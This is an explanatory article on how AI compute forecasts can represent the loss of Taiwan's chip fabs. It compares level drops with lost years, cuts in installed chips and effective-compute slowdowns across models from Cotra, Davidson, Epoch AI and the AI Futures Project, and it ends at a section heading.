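# How to represent the loss of chip fabs in AI compute projections: level drops, lost years and recovery paths

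## How compute forecasts date transformative AI, and where a fab loss enters

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Forecasters count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in chips of some standard type. A compute-based forecast needs estimates of how much compute it would take to train a system with a certain capability and how much compute developers will have in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which they have enough. Many such forecasts try to date transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A model's milestone is the compute level at which it places the arrival of transformative AI or another capability.

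In estimating supply, forecasters usually assume, without saying so, that chip factories will keep running and improving. A war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, would make that assumption false. How far the forecast date then moves depends heavily on which part of the model the forecaster changes.

### The parts of a compute model

A forecast that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put online in 2023 has about the fewest parts a model of this kind can have. For each year it multiplies three quantities and compares the product with a requirement T:

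A × I × F > T

I is spending on the largest training run, in dollars. F is price-performance, the compute that a dollar of hardware buys. I times F gives the training compute of that run in physical operations. A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute yields relative to a reference year. If A is 10, one operation does the work of ten in the reference year. The product of all three is effective compute, and the milestone falls in the first year when it exceeds T. Epoch AI's inputs for 2023 were $61 million for the largest run and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which multiply to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. For later years, Epoch AI applied growth rates taken mostly from historical trends. It ran the model many times with random draws and got a median arrival year of 2029, with a tenth percentile of 2025 and a ninetieth of 2084.

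There are no chips in this chain. Money turns into compute at the going rate, however much of it buyers spend, so a shortage has nowhere to appear. Two more quantities are necessary. The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given time, and chip production is the flow of new AI compute added per year. They fit together like this:

stock next year = stock this year − retired chips + production

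Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute installed and the baseline, the path without any shock, doubles every year (a growth factor g of 2). If no chips retire, factories have to make 100 units in the coming year, as much as in all earlier years combined. If 30% of the old chips retire, factories have to make 130. A milestone that needs a stock of 1,600 units is four years away. The numbers are invented, but whenever compute grows this fast, most of the stock is recently made, and most of what a forecaster counts on for the milestone year does not exist yet.

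### Four models, from Cotra to the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI in 2010, and that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 put the method into its modern form. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into extra compute, and compared the total with projected supply. Her median forecast was 2050. She projected supply with trend lines in which price-performance doubled every two and a half years and spending on the largest run grew quickly to about $200 billion, then by only 3% a year. To include the loss of a fab, a forecaster has to redraw one of these lines by hand.

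Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced those trend lines with a model in which progress depends on investment. Effective compute in the largest training run is still the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, but research spending now drives the first two factors, and AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest of it. In Davidson's best-guess case, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36. With Cotra's distribution of requirements, the median year for automating all cognitive tasks is 2043 instead of 2053. Two features of the model matter for a fab loss. It tracks the stock of AI chips separately from annual production, and it includes a delay between an advance in hardware research and the finished chip, because manufacturers sometimes have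 to upgrade their fabs or build new ones.

Both sets of dates are outdated. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* write-up.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) joins a compute model of this type to a model of the whole economy. Its treatment of hardware is the most explicit of the four. The stock Q, in FLOP per year, changes by

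dQ/dt = I × H − δ × Q

where I is now the rate of spending on new compute and H is price-performance. Epoch AI illustrates H with Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000 and could do roughly 3 × 10^22 operations a year, or about 10^18 per dollar. (The 2023 forecast counted FLOP over a chip's whole life, so the two figures do not compare directly.) The last term is depreciation. Epoch AI sets δ at around 30% a year, since chips both fail and fall behind newer ones. Effective compute is the stock times software efficiency, C = Q × S, and it changes by

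dC/dt = C × (dS/dt)/S − δ × C + I × H × S

Better software makes every installed chip more useful, as the first term shows. Better hardware appears only in the last term, so it helps only through new chips. If no new chips arrive, better chip designs add nothing to compute, but better algorithms keep making the surviving chips more useful.

In GATE, the compute that society assigns to training accumulates in the largest training run. More training lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips and more research. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE with median parameters predicts full-blown AGI, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2034.

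The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, still measures progress in effective compute but doesn't derive the requirement from the brain. It originally estimated the effective compute needed for its first major milestone, the Automated Coder, by extrapolating the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, ranked by how long those tasks take skilled people. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point where a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone comes well before transformative AI as most people use the term. In the same update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026, the group added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers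 and the other on AI companies' revenue. It now gives the most weight to the speed-up method.

The AI Futures Model treats hardware more simply than its predecessors did. The forecasters supply the leading developer's compute as a series of numbers, and the model does not include the automation of chip research or chip production. The series still affects the forecast date. When the forecasters compared the new model with their earlier one, they found that assuming slower growth in compute and research staff delayed the forecast arrival by about one year, and counting the compute spent on experiments delayed it by about another.

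### The research law for algorithmic efficiency

Cotra projected algorithmic progress as a trend in calendar time. The later three models make it depend on research, and they use versions of one law that economists first wrote down for productivity growth. In GATE's notation, with R for research input:

(dS/dt) / S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

The left side is the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. More research raises this rate, but λ is usually below 1, which means that doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the economists' term "stepping on toes" for this, since researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. The term S^(−φ) makes each further gain harder when φ is positive, because people find the easy improvements first. A negative φ would mean that old discoveries make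 new ones easier. The constant θ is chosen to fit the equation to data.

When λ is 1, S is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/φ, so φ can be calculated from Davidson's estimates. In the Open Philanthropy report, software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending on software research. That makes φ 0.8, and the next doubling of efficiency takes about 74% more research than everyone has done to date. The report also applies the law to hardware, where FLOP per dollar doubles about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. That makes φ 0.2, and the next doubling takes 15% more research. The software figure is weak because Davidson called his estimate of past spending growth shaky and measured rates of past algorithmic progress differ widely.

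If research input R stays flat, the growth rate of S falls each year. It stays steady only if R grows exponentially, and if R grows at rate n, the growth rate of S approaches λn/φ. GATE also allows for a maximum S, with a factor that shrinks the growth rate towards zero as S nears it.

The models disagree about what R is, and for a fab loss that is the most important thing about the law. In GATE it is money. In Davidson's model it is the work of people and AI systems, with a possible bottleneck in the computers on which they run experiments. The AI Futures Model combines coding labour, experiment compute and what its builders call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) R is experiment compute alone, on the argument that compute could plausibly be the main thing holding research back:

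dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives GATE's equation, with β in place of φ and experiment compute E in place of R. In this version, losing chips reduces the compute available for training and also slows the research that would have made the remaining chips more productive. If R is money or labour, losing chips does not directly slow that research.

### What a fab does, and where its loss enters

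A fab is a factory that makes chips by building circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer, in hundreds of steps over several months. Other plants then cut up the wafers and package the chips with memory. Firms such as Nvidia design AI chips but own no fabs to make them, so they order from a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. The best AI chips need a leading-edge process, meaning one at or near the most advanced in volume production, and very few companies can run one. TSMC's plants in Taiwan do nearly all of this work, according to Epoch AI's analysis of how the war in Iran affects AI. *GATE* estimates that a new fab takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, if the builder already has the machines, engineers and process. Chips that have already left Taiwan would keep working even if the fabs were lost.

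Most published forecasts leave out the loss of Taiwan's fabs, an omission that *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes. To estimate when transformative AI would arrive without those fabs, a forecaster therefore has to alter a model that assumes they keep operating, and can do so in five places.

- The stock. The modeller removes a share of installed chips once and leaves the rest alone. In the example, 100 units become 60 overnight, and the factories still deliver what they had planned. This describes wrecked or confiscated data centres much better than it describes wrecked fabs.
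- Production. The 100 installed units stay where they are, but some or all of the coming year's new units never arrive. It is the most literal way to enter a fab loss. Davidson's model has a variable for annual production. GATE's stock equation has none for fab capacity, so there the modeller has to cap the whole term I × H.
- The price. Buyers can still get chips but pay more for each. GATE already contains something like this in its adjustment costs, which make new compute dearer the faster society tries to add it.
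- Price-performance. If the world loses the leading-edge process as well as the buildings, later chips come from older technology and give less compute per dollar. The modeller then lowers H, or slows its growth, for many years.
- The growth rate. A lower g, for a while or for good, is the coarsest choice, since it folds the other four into a single number. It is also the easiest in a model like the AI Futures Project's, where compute is a series that the user can simply retype.

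The same fab loss can have different effects in different models. In Epoch AI's 2023 forecast, spending, hardware and algorithms follow separate paths, so a shock to hardware leaves the other two unchanged. In GATE and in Davidson's model, less compute means less automation, which reduces output and the money available for the next round of chips, so the first loss leads to further losses. Epoch AI's forecast can also make a fab loss appear to increase compute. It computes a chip's working life as 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly improvement in chips, because owners replace hardware more slowly when new chips are hardly better. A chip therefore lasts three years at 30% improvement and twelve at zero. If a user represents the loss of the leading-edge process by cutting r from 30% to zero, the operations each chip delivers over its life quadruple, and so does the FLOP per dollar,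 in the same year that the shock should make compute scarcer.

The other common danger is counting the shortage twice, by halving production and then also halving the compute that each dollar buys to allow for higher chip prices. Prices rise after a fab loss because there are fewer chips to sell, so both adjustments represent the same shortage.

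## When a level drop equals lost years, and when it does not

Some forecasters state the damage from a fab loss as a share of compute, such as 80%, and others as a length of time, such as three years. A share usually means a level drop, in which compute stays below the baseline by a constant factor and grows at the same rate. A length of time usually means lost years, in which the path after the loss is the baseline shifted later. While the baseline grows at a constant rate, both descriptions give the same path and a short formula converts one into the other, but they give different paths once growth slows.

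### The conversion formula

Let C₀ be today's compute and let the baseline multiply by g each year, so that it stands at C₀ × g^t after t years. The baseline reaches a milestone M in year T, when C₀ × g^T = M. On a path lower by a factor k, compute is C₀ × g^t / k, and this equals M when g^t = k × g^T. Taking logarithms gives the delay:

t − T = log(k) / log(g)

The delay does not depend on M or C₀, so every milestone slips by the same number of years. Conversely, a delay of D years puts the path below the baseline by a factor of k = g^D, which is a fractional loss of 1 − g^(−D).

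It can be easier to think in doublings. An 80% drop leaves a fifth of the compute, so k is 5, and compute has to double 2.3 times to recover. The delay is that number multiplied by the doubling time. A 50% drop takes one doubling to make up, and a 90% drop takes 3.3. Going from a 90% loss to a 95% loss adds one more doubling, as much as the first 50% did, so a small disagreement about a very large loss can change the delay more than a big disagreement about a moderate one.

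### What the growth factor is now

The formula is exact, but g is uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), written for a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts yearly growth in the world's AI compute at 3.4× in the past, about 2.2× today and 1.25× by 2031. An 80% drop equals 1.3 lost years at 3.4×, 2.0 at 2.2× and 7.2 at 1.25×.

The 1.25× is the least certain of these rates. Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown to supply bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. It forecasts that AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. But it also calculates that the roughly 700 EUV machines expected by then could in theory produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. The number of machines alone therefore doesn't limit growth to 1.25×. That rate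 also depends on how fast memory and packaging expand and how much EUV capacity other chips use.

Sales data confirm that growth in AI computing power has slowed since 2023, but not that it is still slowing. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with Epoch AI's figure of roughly 6× for 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Total capacity grew 2.6× in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate.

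At the fast end, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months indefinitely. The table applies the formula to each of these rates, assuming the rate stays constant throughout the delay.

| What grows | Growth factor g | Delay from an 80% drop | Drop equal to three lost years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute in *Agreements Have a Clock* | 4.0 | 1.2 years | 98% |
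| World AI compute, past (Europe 2031) | 3.4 | 1.3 years | 97% |
| Total capacity, latest year (Epoch AI) | 2.6 | 1.7 years | 94% |
| Capacity sold per quarter since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 1.8 years | 94% |
| World AI compute, today (Europe 2031) | 2.2 | 2.0 years | 91% |
| World AI compute, expected by 2031 (Europe 2031) | 1.25 | 7.2 years | 49% |

The rows do not all use the same unit. Europe 2031 counts gigawatts, while Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. Newer chips do more operations per watt, so operations grow faster than gigawatts. In Epoch AI's chip data, the H100 does about 1.8 times as many operations per watt as the A100, which Nvidia released two years earlier, an improvement of roughly 35% a year. If that rate continued, annual growth of 1.25× in gigawatts would mean about 1.7× in operations, and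 an 80% drop would equal about three lost years instead of seven. A forecaster whose milestone is in FLOP will therefore greatly overestimate the delay if they take g from a forecast in gigawatts.

The growth rate also depends on which computers the milestone concerns. According to Epoch AI, the record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, an 80% drop equals 16 months of growth.

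### What happens when the baseline slows

On a baseline of any shape, a path lower by a factor k reaches the milestone at the moment when the baseline would have reached k times the milestone. With D for the delay:

C(T + D) = k × C(T)

So the delay is the time the baseline takes to grow k-fold after passing the milestone. Today's growth rate is the wrong one to use if growth is about to slow. An 80% drop at 2.2× annual growth causes a two-year delay only if baseline compute keeps growing at that rate until it reaches five times the milestone.

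The next table uses a baseline that slows roughly as Europe 2031 projects. It starts at 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, grows by factors of 2.2, 1.9, 1.65, 1.43 and 1.25 in successive years, and then continues at 1.25× a year. The rates between the first and last are interpolated, and growth in 2025 is also assumed to be 2.2×. The last two columns compare an 80% level drop with two lost years, which would be about the same if growth stayed at 2.2×.

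| Start of year | Baseline | Delay in reaching this level if the path is 80% lower | Shortfall that year if the path is two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 66 GW | 3.5 years | 79% |
| 2028 | 125 GW | 5.4 years | 76% |
| 2029 | 207 GW | 6.6 years | 68% |
| 2030 | 296 GW | 7.2 years | 58% |
| 2031 | 370 GW | 7.2 years | 44% |

If compute stays 80% below the baseline, the delay doubles between the 2027 and 2031 milestones, while a fixed two-year delay produces a shortfall that nearly halves over the same period. Both paths start from the same loss, but by 2031 the path that is two years late has 56% of the baseline's compute and the path that is 80% lower has 20%.

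Suppose growth stopped and the baseline levelled off permanently at 370 GW. The path 80% below it would level off at 74 GW and never reach the 125 GW that the baseline passes in 2028, but the path two years late would still reach every level the baseline reaches. If growth sped up instead, perhaps because AI helped to build chip factories, the same percentage drop would delay later milestones by fewer years than earlier ones.

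*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects that a slowing baseline can delay late milestones by years, even without a shock. Its milestones are time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. The paper assumes that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, and that compute follows OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards this harder milestone happens after growth has slowed. When the model also allows for diminishing returns to compute, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

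These projections are mainly illustrative, and they assume that compute, rather than labour, limits research. But anyone who adds a fab loss to such a baseline has to count the two delays separately. The slowdown has already moved the milestone from 2029 to 2033, and a level drop would delay it further, by more than the same drop would have delayed it from 2029.

### Why the reason for the slowdown matters

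Whether a shock is better described as a level drop or as lost years depends partly on why the baseline slows. Growth might slow because of the date or because of the size that the compute stock has reached. (The shock may also slow growth itself, for instance if the world loses the leading-edge process, but the question here is about slowing that would have happened anyway.)

If the growth rate depends only on the date, compute follows

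dC/dt = r(t) × C

where r(t) is the growth rate at time t. Dividing the whole path by 5 gives another solution of this equation, while shifting it by two years generally does not. A shock then leaves a level drop, because in 2031 the damaged path grows at the 2031 rate like any other. If growth depends only on size, the equation is

dC/dt = f(C)

and it works the other way round. A world knocked back to the compute of two years ago grows as fast as it grew two years ago, so it retraces the old path two years late. When growth is constant, both equations hold at once, and this is why the two descriptions coincide in that case.

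Epoch AI's analysis of lead times describes how growth slows as a developer's compute stock gets larger. A developer can rent a few chips within days, but larger amounts of compute require new data centres, then power plants, then new fabs, and each takes longer than the last. Epoch AI's best guess is that every further tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a project and using it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made the estimate, and its stock was growing by about 2.2× a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The later date implies average growth of about 1.5× a year. At that rate, an 80% drop sets the stock back nearly four years instead of two. That figure still treats the loss as a level drop. If lead times shortened again because the stock was smaller, growth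 after the shock would be faster and the delay shorter.

Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times could increase more slowly than this. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take one to two years, and governments could pay to speed up other projects.

Europe 2031's bottleneck is closer to a limit by date. The number of EUV machines depends on how many their maker, ASML, has been able to deliver by a given year, and a smaller stock of AI chips would not make ASML deliver faster. A real slowdown probably has causes of both kinds, so the damaged path would fall between the two columns of the table.

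### Milestones that depend on accumulated work

Even at constant growth, the formula only gives the date when compute reaches a given level. Some models define the milestone by something other than compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute grows at a constant rate, but capability builds up through research. Capability is measured on a scale from 0, where AI can automate coding, to 1, where AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. It grows at a rate proportional to the square root of the compute used for research. More capable AI also speeds up research, which is up to ten times as fast at the top of the scale for the same compute.

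In that model's baseline, going from 0 to 1 takes about 18 months. If compute were 80% lower from the start, the conversion formula would give a delay of 14 months, but solving the model's equations gives about 10. A full 14-month shift would also set back the capability that developers had at the start, which losing compute does not do.

### "Three years" and "80%"

Two forecasters who give different figures may therefore agree. Someone who expects to lose three years and someone who expects to lose 80% hold the same view if both think compute will grow at 1.71× a year, since 1.71 cubed is about 5 and an 80% drop divides compute by 5. At 2.2×, three lost years amount to a 91% drop, which leaves less than half as much compute as an 80% drop. At 1.25×, three lost years amount to only a 49% drop, and an 80% drop equals 7.2 lost years.

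The two figures may also refer to different events. "Three years" might be the estimated time to rebuild, after which growth resumes from where it stopped. "80%" might be Taiwan's share of some kind of production, which does not indicate how long the loss lasts or how much compute is already installed.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two published estimates that are hard to compare for this reason. The first is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. If this meant 20 lost months of compute, it would be a 73% drop at 2.2× growth and a 31% drop at 1.25×. But a rival that matches TSMC's technology may still make far fewer chips, and the estimate gives no production level for the months before it catches up. The second is that global microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". This is a fixed level for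 all microprocessors, not just AI chips. A fixed level falls further behind a growing baseline every year, so no single k or D describes the loss.

Forecasters can find out whether they disagree by choosing a compute level and each estimating when the world will reach it, with and without the shock. They also need to share a baseline, because otherwise their dates may differ only because they expect different growth, even if they agree about the shock.

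### A running example

The following sections apply each kind of loss to one simple world. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

As in the earlier example, today's compute stock is 100 units and doubles every year, and chips do not wear out. Annual production also doubles, from 50 units in the past year to 100 in the coming one, then 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The shock happens today. The main milestone is 3,200 units, or 32 times today's stock, which the baseline reaches in five years. A nearer milestone is 200 units, or twice today's stock, which the baseline reaches in one year. Both are levels of physical compute. Algorithms stay fixed here, and a later section covers changes in them.

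Doubling is a little slower than the current estimates of 2.2× to 2.6× and keeps the arithmetic simple. Ignoring wear makes little difference while compute grows this fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does not subtract retired chips either, because the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock (75% in the example). Wear would matter more if production stopped, because no new chips would replace those that fail.

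With g at 2, an 80% level drop equals 2.3 lost years, and three lost years equal an 87.5% drop. But an 80% drop that began today would leave 20 units out of 100, and losing a fab does not destroy installed chips. The stock can fall behind the baseline only as deliveries fail to arrive. For the nearer milestone, the missing deliveries are the 100 units due in the coming year. For the main milestone, they could be any of the 3,100 units not yet made, and factories would make more than half of those in the fifth year.

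## A one-time cut in installed chips

Suppose an attack destroys a share f of the world's AI chips today, while the factories go on delivering exactly what they had planned. In the running example the baseline stock after t years is 2^t times today's. The destroyed chips would still have been part of it, so the stock relative to today becomes

2^t − f

A one-time cut leaves a fixed gap to the baseline, measured in chips. If the cut removes 80 of 100 units, the stock is still 80 units short five years later. But the baseline doubles each year, so the shortfall drops from 80% of the baseline at first to 40% after one year, 10% after three and 2.5% after five.

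### Why the delay can be 13 days

A milestone of m times today's stock now arrives when 2^t = m + f, whereas the baseline reaches it when 2^t = m. The difference is the delay in years:

log(1 + f/m) / log(2)

Losing 80% of the stock delays the nearer milestone of 200 units (m = 2) by 0.49 years, or about six months, and the main milestone of 3,200 units (m = 32) by 0.036 years, or 13 days. The table gives other sizes of loss and compares each with a level drop of the same size.

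| Share lost | Stock cut: delay to 200 units | Stock cut: delay to 3,200 units | Level drop: delay to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 months | 8 days | 1.0 year |
| 80% | 5.8 months | 13 days | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 6.4 months | 15 days | 3.3 years |
| 100% | 7.0 months | 16 days | never arrives |

When the baseline reaches 3,200 units, the factories are making about six units a day, so they need about 13 days to make another 80. When the baseline reaches 200 units, they are making only about 0.4 units a day, so the same 80 units take months. Most of the chips needed for a distant milestone have not been made yet, so they cannot be destroyed now.

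The delay from a stock cut in this example is at most one year, which is the doubling time. Even if the world lost every chip, the factories would deliver 100 units in the coming year and restore today's stock.

Losing installed chips causes a longer delay when compute is growing more slowly. If compute grew by only 1.25× a year, the rate Europe 2031 projects by the end of its forecast, the factories would make 25 units in the coming year. An 80% cut would then delay a milestone five years away by a little over a year. At the 2.6× that Epoch AI estimated for the latest year, the delay would be less than three days. Allowing for wear also shortens the delay. If 30% of chips retired each year, only about 13 of the 80 destroyed units would still have been working after five years, and the delay to the main milestone would be about two days.

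The nearer milestone has become more relevant during 2026. In November the AI Futures Project published a forecast update whose title places the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, in 2027. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. If a milestone is only a year away, much of the compute for it already exists, and losing that compute delays the milestone by months.

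### Data centres and fabs

Losing a fab destroys no installed chips, so a forecaster who models the loss as a cut in the stock overstates the harm during the first year and misses most of it afterward. A world that loses 80% of its stock today starts with 20 units, while one that permanently loses 80% of its chip production starts with 100. After a year both have 120, by a coincidence of the numbers. After five years the first has 3,120 and the second has 720.

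*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* shows the same pattern in its model of strikes on national compute. Destroying 50% to 90% of installed compute has very little effect because new chips soon far exceed the loss, while attacks on the chip supply chain cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long.

A one-time cut in installed chips suits confiscation and attacks on data centres better than it suits the loss of fabs. For confiscation, the size of the cut depends on whose compute the model tracks. If a government seizes one company's chips and gives them to another developer, the first company's stock of chips falls but the world's stays the same. If the government switches the chips off, both fall.

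Even after an attack on data centres, it is a strong assumption that production continues as planned, because new chips need buildings and electricity. Large sites take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites examples including a campus in Abilene, Texas, which its developer Crusoe aimed to expand to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, and Meta's Hyperion, a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts with a lead time of four to five years. If the attackers spare the sites under construction, the coming year's chips can still be installed and the formula holds. If the attack puts every later site a year behind schedule, each new chip waits a year in a warehouse. The stock after the first year is then 2^(t−1) − f, and every delay in the table grows by exactly one year. The main milestone slips by a year and 13 days, and the late sites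 cause the year.

### Effective compute after a tenfold cut

The milestones so far have been levels of physical compute, but an AI company that loses chips also trains its models more slowly and runs fewer of the experiments that improve its algorithms. An analysis posted online in 2026 estimates the combined effect for a company that loses nine-tenths of its research compute, with tenfold cuts to experiments, AI agents that do research, and the final training runs of the best models. Its median estimate is that progress becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

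The analyst measures the capability of the company's best model by its effective training compute, E, which builds up as training proceeds:

dE/dt = S × P

P is the number of training operations the company performs per year, and S is algorithmic efficiency at that moment. (In an earlier formula, E stood for experiment compute.) Each operation is weighted by the efficiency of the algorithms in use when the company performs it, so a better algorithm raises the value of later training but not of past training.

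The usual definition, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives, simply multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency. The product is correct for a single run that uses the same algorithms from beginning to end. The analyst's complaint is about models that apply it to C, the total of all training compute spent to date:

E = C × S

The analyst attributes this formula to Davidson's model in the Open Philanthropy report, to *GATE* and to the AI Futures Model. It does little harm while compute and algorithms both grow at constant rates, because the two equations then differ only by a constant factor and imply the same growth rate for E. After a sudden cut, they no longer differ only by a constant factor. The cut reduces P, the rate of training, but P does not appear in C × S, so the modeller has to express the cut in terms of C. There are two obvious ways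 to do so.

Take a company that has done 100 units of training at an efficiency of 1, so that E is 100. It then loses nine-tenths of its compute and does only 10 units of training in the next year, with algorithms that are twice as efficient. (Assume for now that the cut doesn't slow algorithmic progress.)

| Method | Effective compute just after the cut | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Add up training at the efficiency of its time | 100 | 100 + 10 × 2 = 120 |
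| Multiply, and cut C tenfold | 10 | (10 + 10) × 2 = 40 |
| Multiply, and leave C alone | 100 | (100 + 10) × 2 = 220 |

Cutting C overstates the damage because it immediately removes 90% of the best model's effective compute, as if the company had to retrain the model on the smaller budget. The company still has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so it can keep improving the model and use it to speed up research.

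Leaving C alone understates the damage. Effective compute more than doubles in a year when the company did hardly any training, because the formula also applies the new algorithms to the old 100 units. To get that benefit, the company would have to repeat the old training with the new algorithms, which it no longer has the compute to do. According to the analyst, a tenfold cut slows progress by about half at most under this method, because algorithms account for most of the growth in effective compute and C barely changes over the period that matters.

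The argument is sound, and the AI Futures Project no longer relies on the simple product. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the project's model has explicitly simulated the leading company's training run, because a developer has to train a model before benefiting from a software improvement. The change somewhat slows the forecast progress from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. It also lets the forecasters estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute for AI development, which the old product handled badly.

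### Where the factor of six comes from

The slowdown follows from the growth rate of effective compute, which is r = S × P / E. A tenfold cut in P divides r by ten at once. It does not stay there, because r changes according to

dr/dt = r × (p − r)

where p is the growth rate of S × P. While r is below p, it rises. The company has lost most of its training speed, but better algorithms keep making each operation more productive, so the 10 units it can still afford count for more and more. In the analysis compute stays frozen after the cut, which makes p simply the growth rate of S. Capability therefore ends up growing as fast as the algorithms improve.

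The algorithms also improve more slowly than before, because the company has less compute for experiments and AI researchers. Say that the cut divides research effort by k. This k is below 10, since research needs more than compute. The analysis then uses the research law described earlier, where φ measures how much harder each improvement makes the next. Let N be the slowdown at a given level of capability, compared with a company that kept its compute:

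N = k × (10/N)^φ

The first factor is the direct loss of research effort. The second appears because the damaged company reaches each level of capability with less training compute and better algorithms. Once r has settled, its algorithms at that level are 10/N times as efficient as those of the undamaged company. With N at 6, that is about 1.7 times. It has already made more of the easy improvements, so the next one takes more work. Solving for N gives

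N = (k × 10^φ)^(1/(1+φ))

If φ is close to zero, N is close to k. If φ is very large, algorithmic progress can barely compensate for the lost training, and N approaches 10. If φ is 0.8, the value that Davidson's estimates imply, and the cut reduces research effort by a factor of 4, N is 6.0. If effort falls only by a factor of 2.5, N is 4.6.

The analyst got the published range of 3.5 to 8 by adding the new equation to the AI Futures Model and running it many times with different parameters. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast algorithms are improving now. The analyst's rough figure is tenfold a year, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates about 3.5-fold. The next most important parameter was how strongly algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute. Its value comes from a poll of AI researchers, and nobody has tested it with a cut this large.

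If research effort responds to compute in the same way over the whole range, the formula can be rescaled to other cuts. A sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut then implies a slowdown of about 3.5 times for an 80% cut. The formula also applies to a sudden release of extra compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses a proposed deal between the United States and China that would pause software progress from about 2030 while compute grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion would run about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040, according to figures quoted in discussion of the paper. Those figures correspond to a speed-up of about five times for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut.

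One reader objected to the 25 and the 600 because some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers have to wait a week to see how an attempt went, more chips won't shorten the wait. By the same reasoning, a cut in chips should cause a smaller slowdown, since losing chips doesn't make the wait longer.

### What the sixfold slowdown assumes

N depends somewhat on the date of the cut. With the other parameters at their median values, it ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable the company's AI is at the time. A comment below the analysis gives a median of about 5, based on the simulation charts, for a cut two years before the Automated Coder. At that stage people still do more of the research, and the assumption that research effort responds to compute at a constant rate is less secure.

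The equation also treats all AI progress as one continuous training run. Developers sometimes start over, for example when they adopt a new architecture that can't build on the old model. A new run begins with E at zero, and a run that used to take three months would take thirty months with a tenth of the chips, unless better algorithms shortened it. The analyst therefore expects a real tenfold cut to slow progress somewhat more than the equation implies.

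The comparison is between two companies that both stop adding compute and staff when they reach the first milestone. One keeps all its compute and the other is cut to a tenth of its compute. N is the ratio of the times they take to reach the next milestone. The company that lost compute would fall behind by more than a factor of six compared with a company whose compute kept growing.

This analysis also differs from the stock cut in the running example because it freezes compute after the cut. In the running example, the factories keep delivering, and a world that loses 90% of its chips is back to 100 units after 11 months. A sixfold slowdown can last for years only if something keeps compute down, such as an agreement that limits it, repeated attacks on new data centres, or the loss of the fabs as well. If the world lost all its fabs but no data centres, compute would stay at its old level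 until chips wore out. The undamaged company in the analysis is in that situation, so the factor of six does not measure the effect of losing fabs.

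## A halt or a lasting cut in chip production

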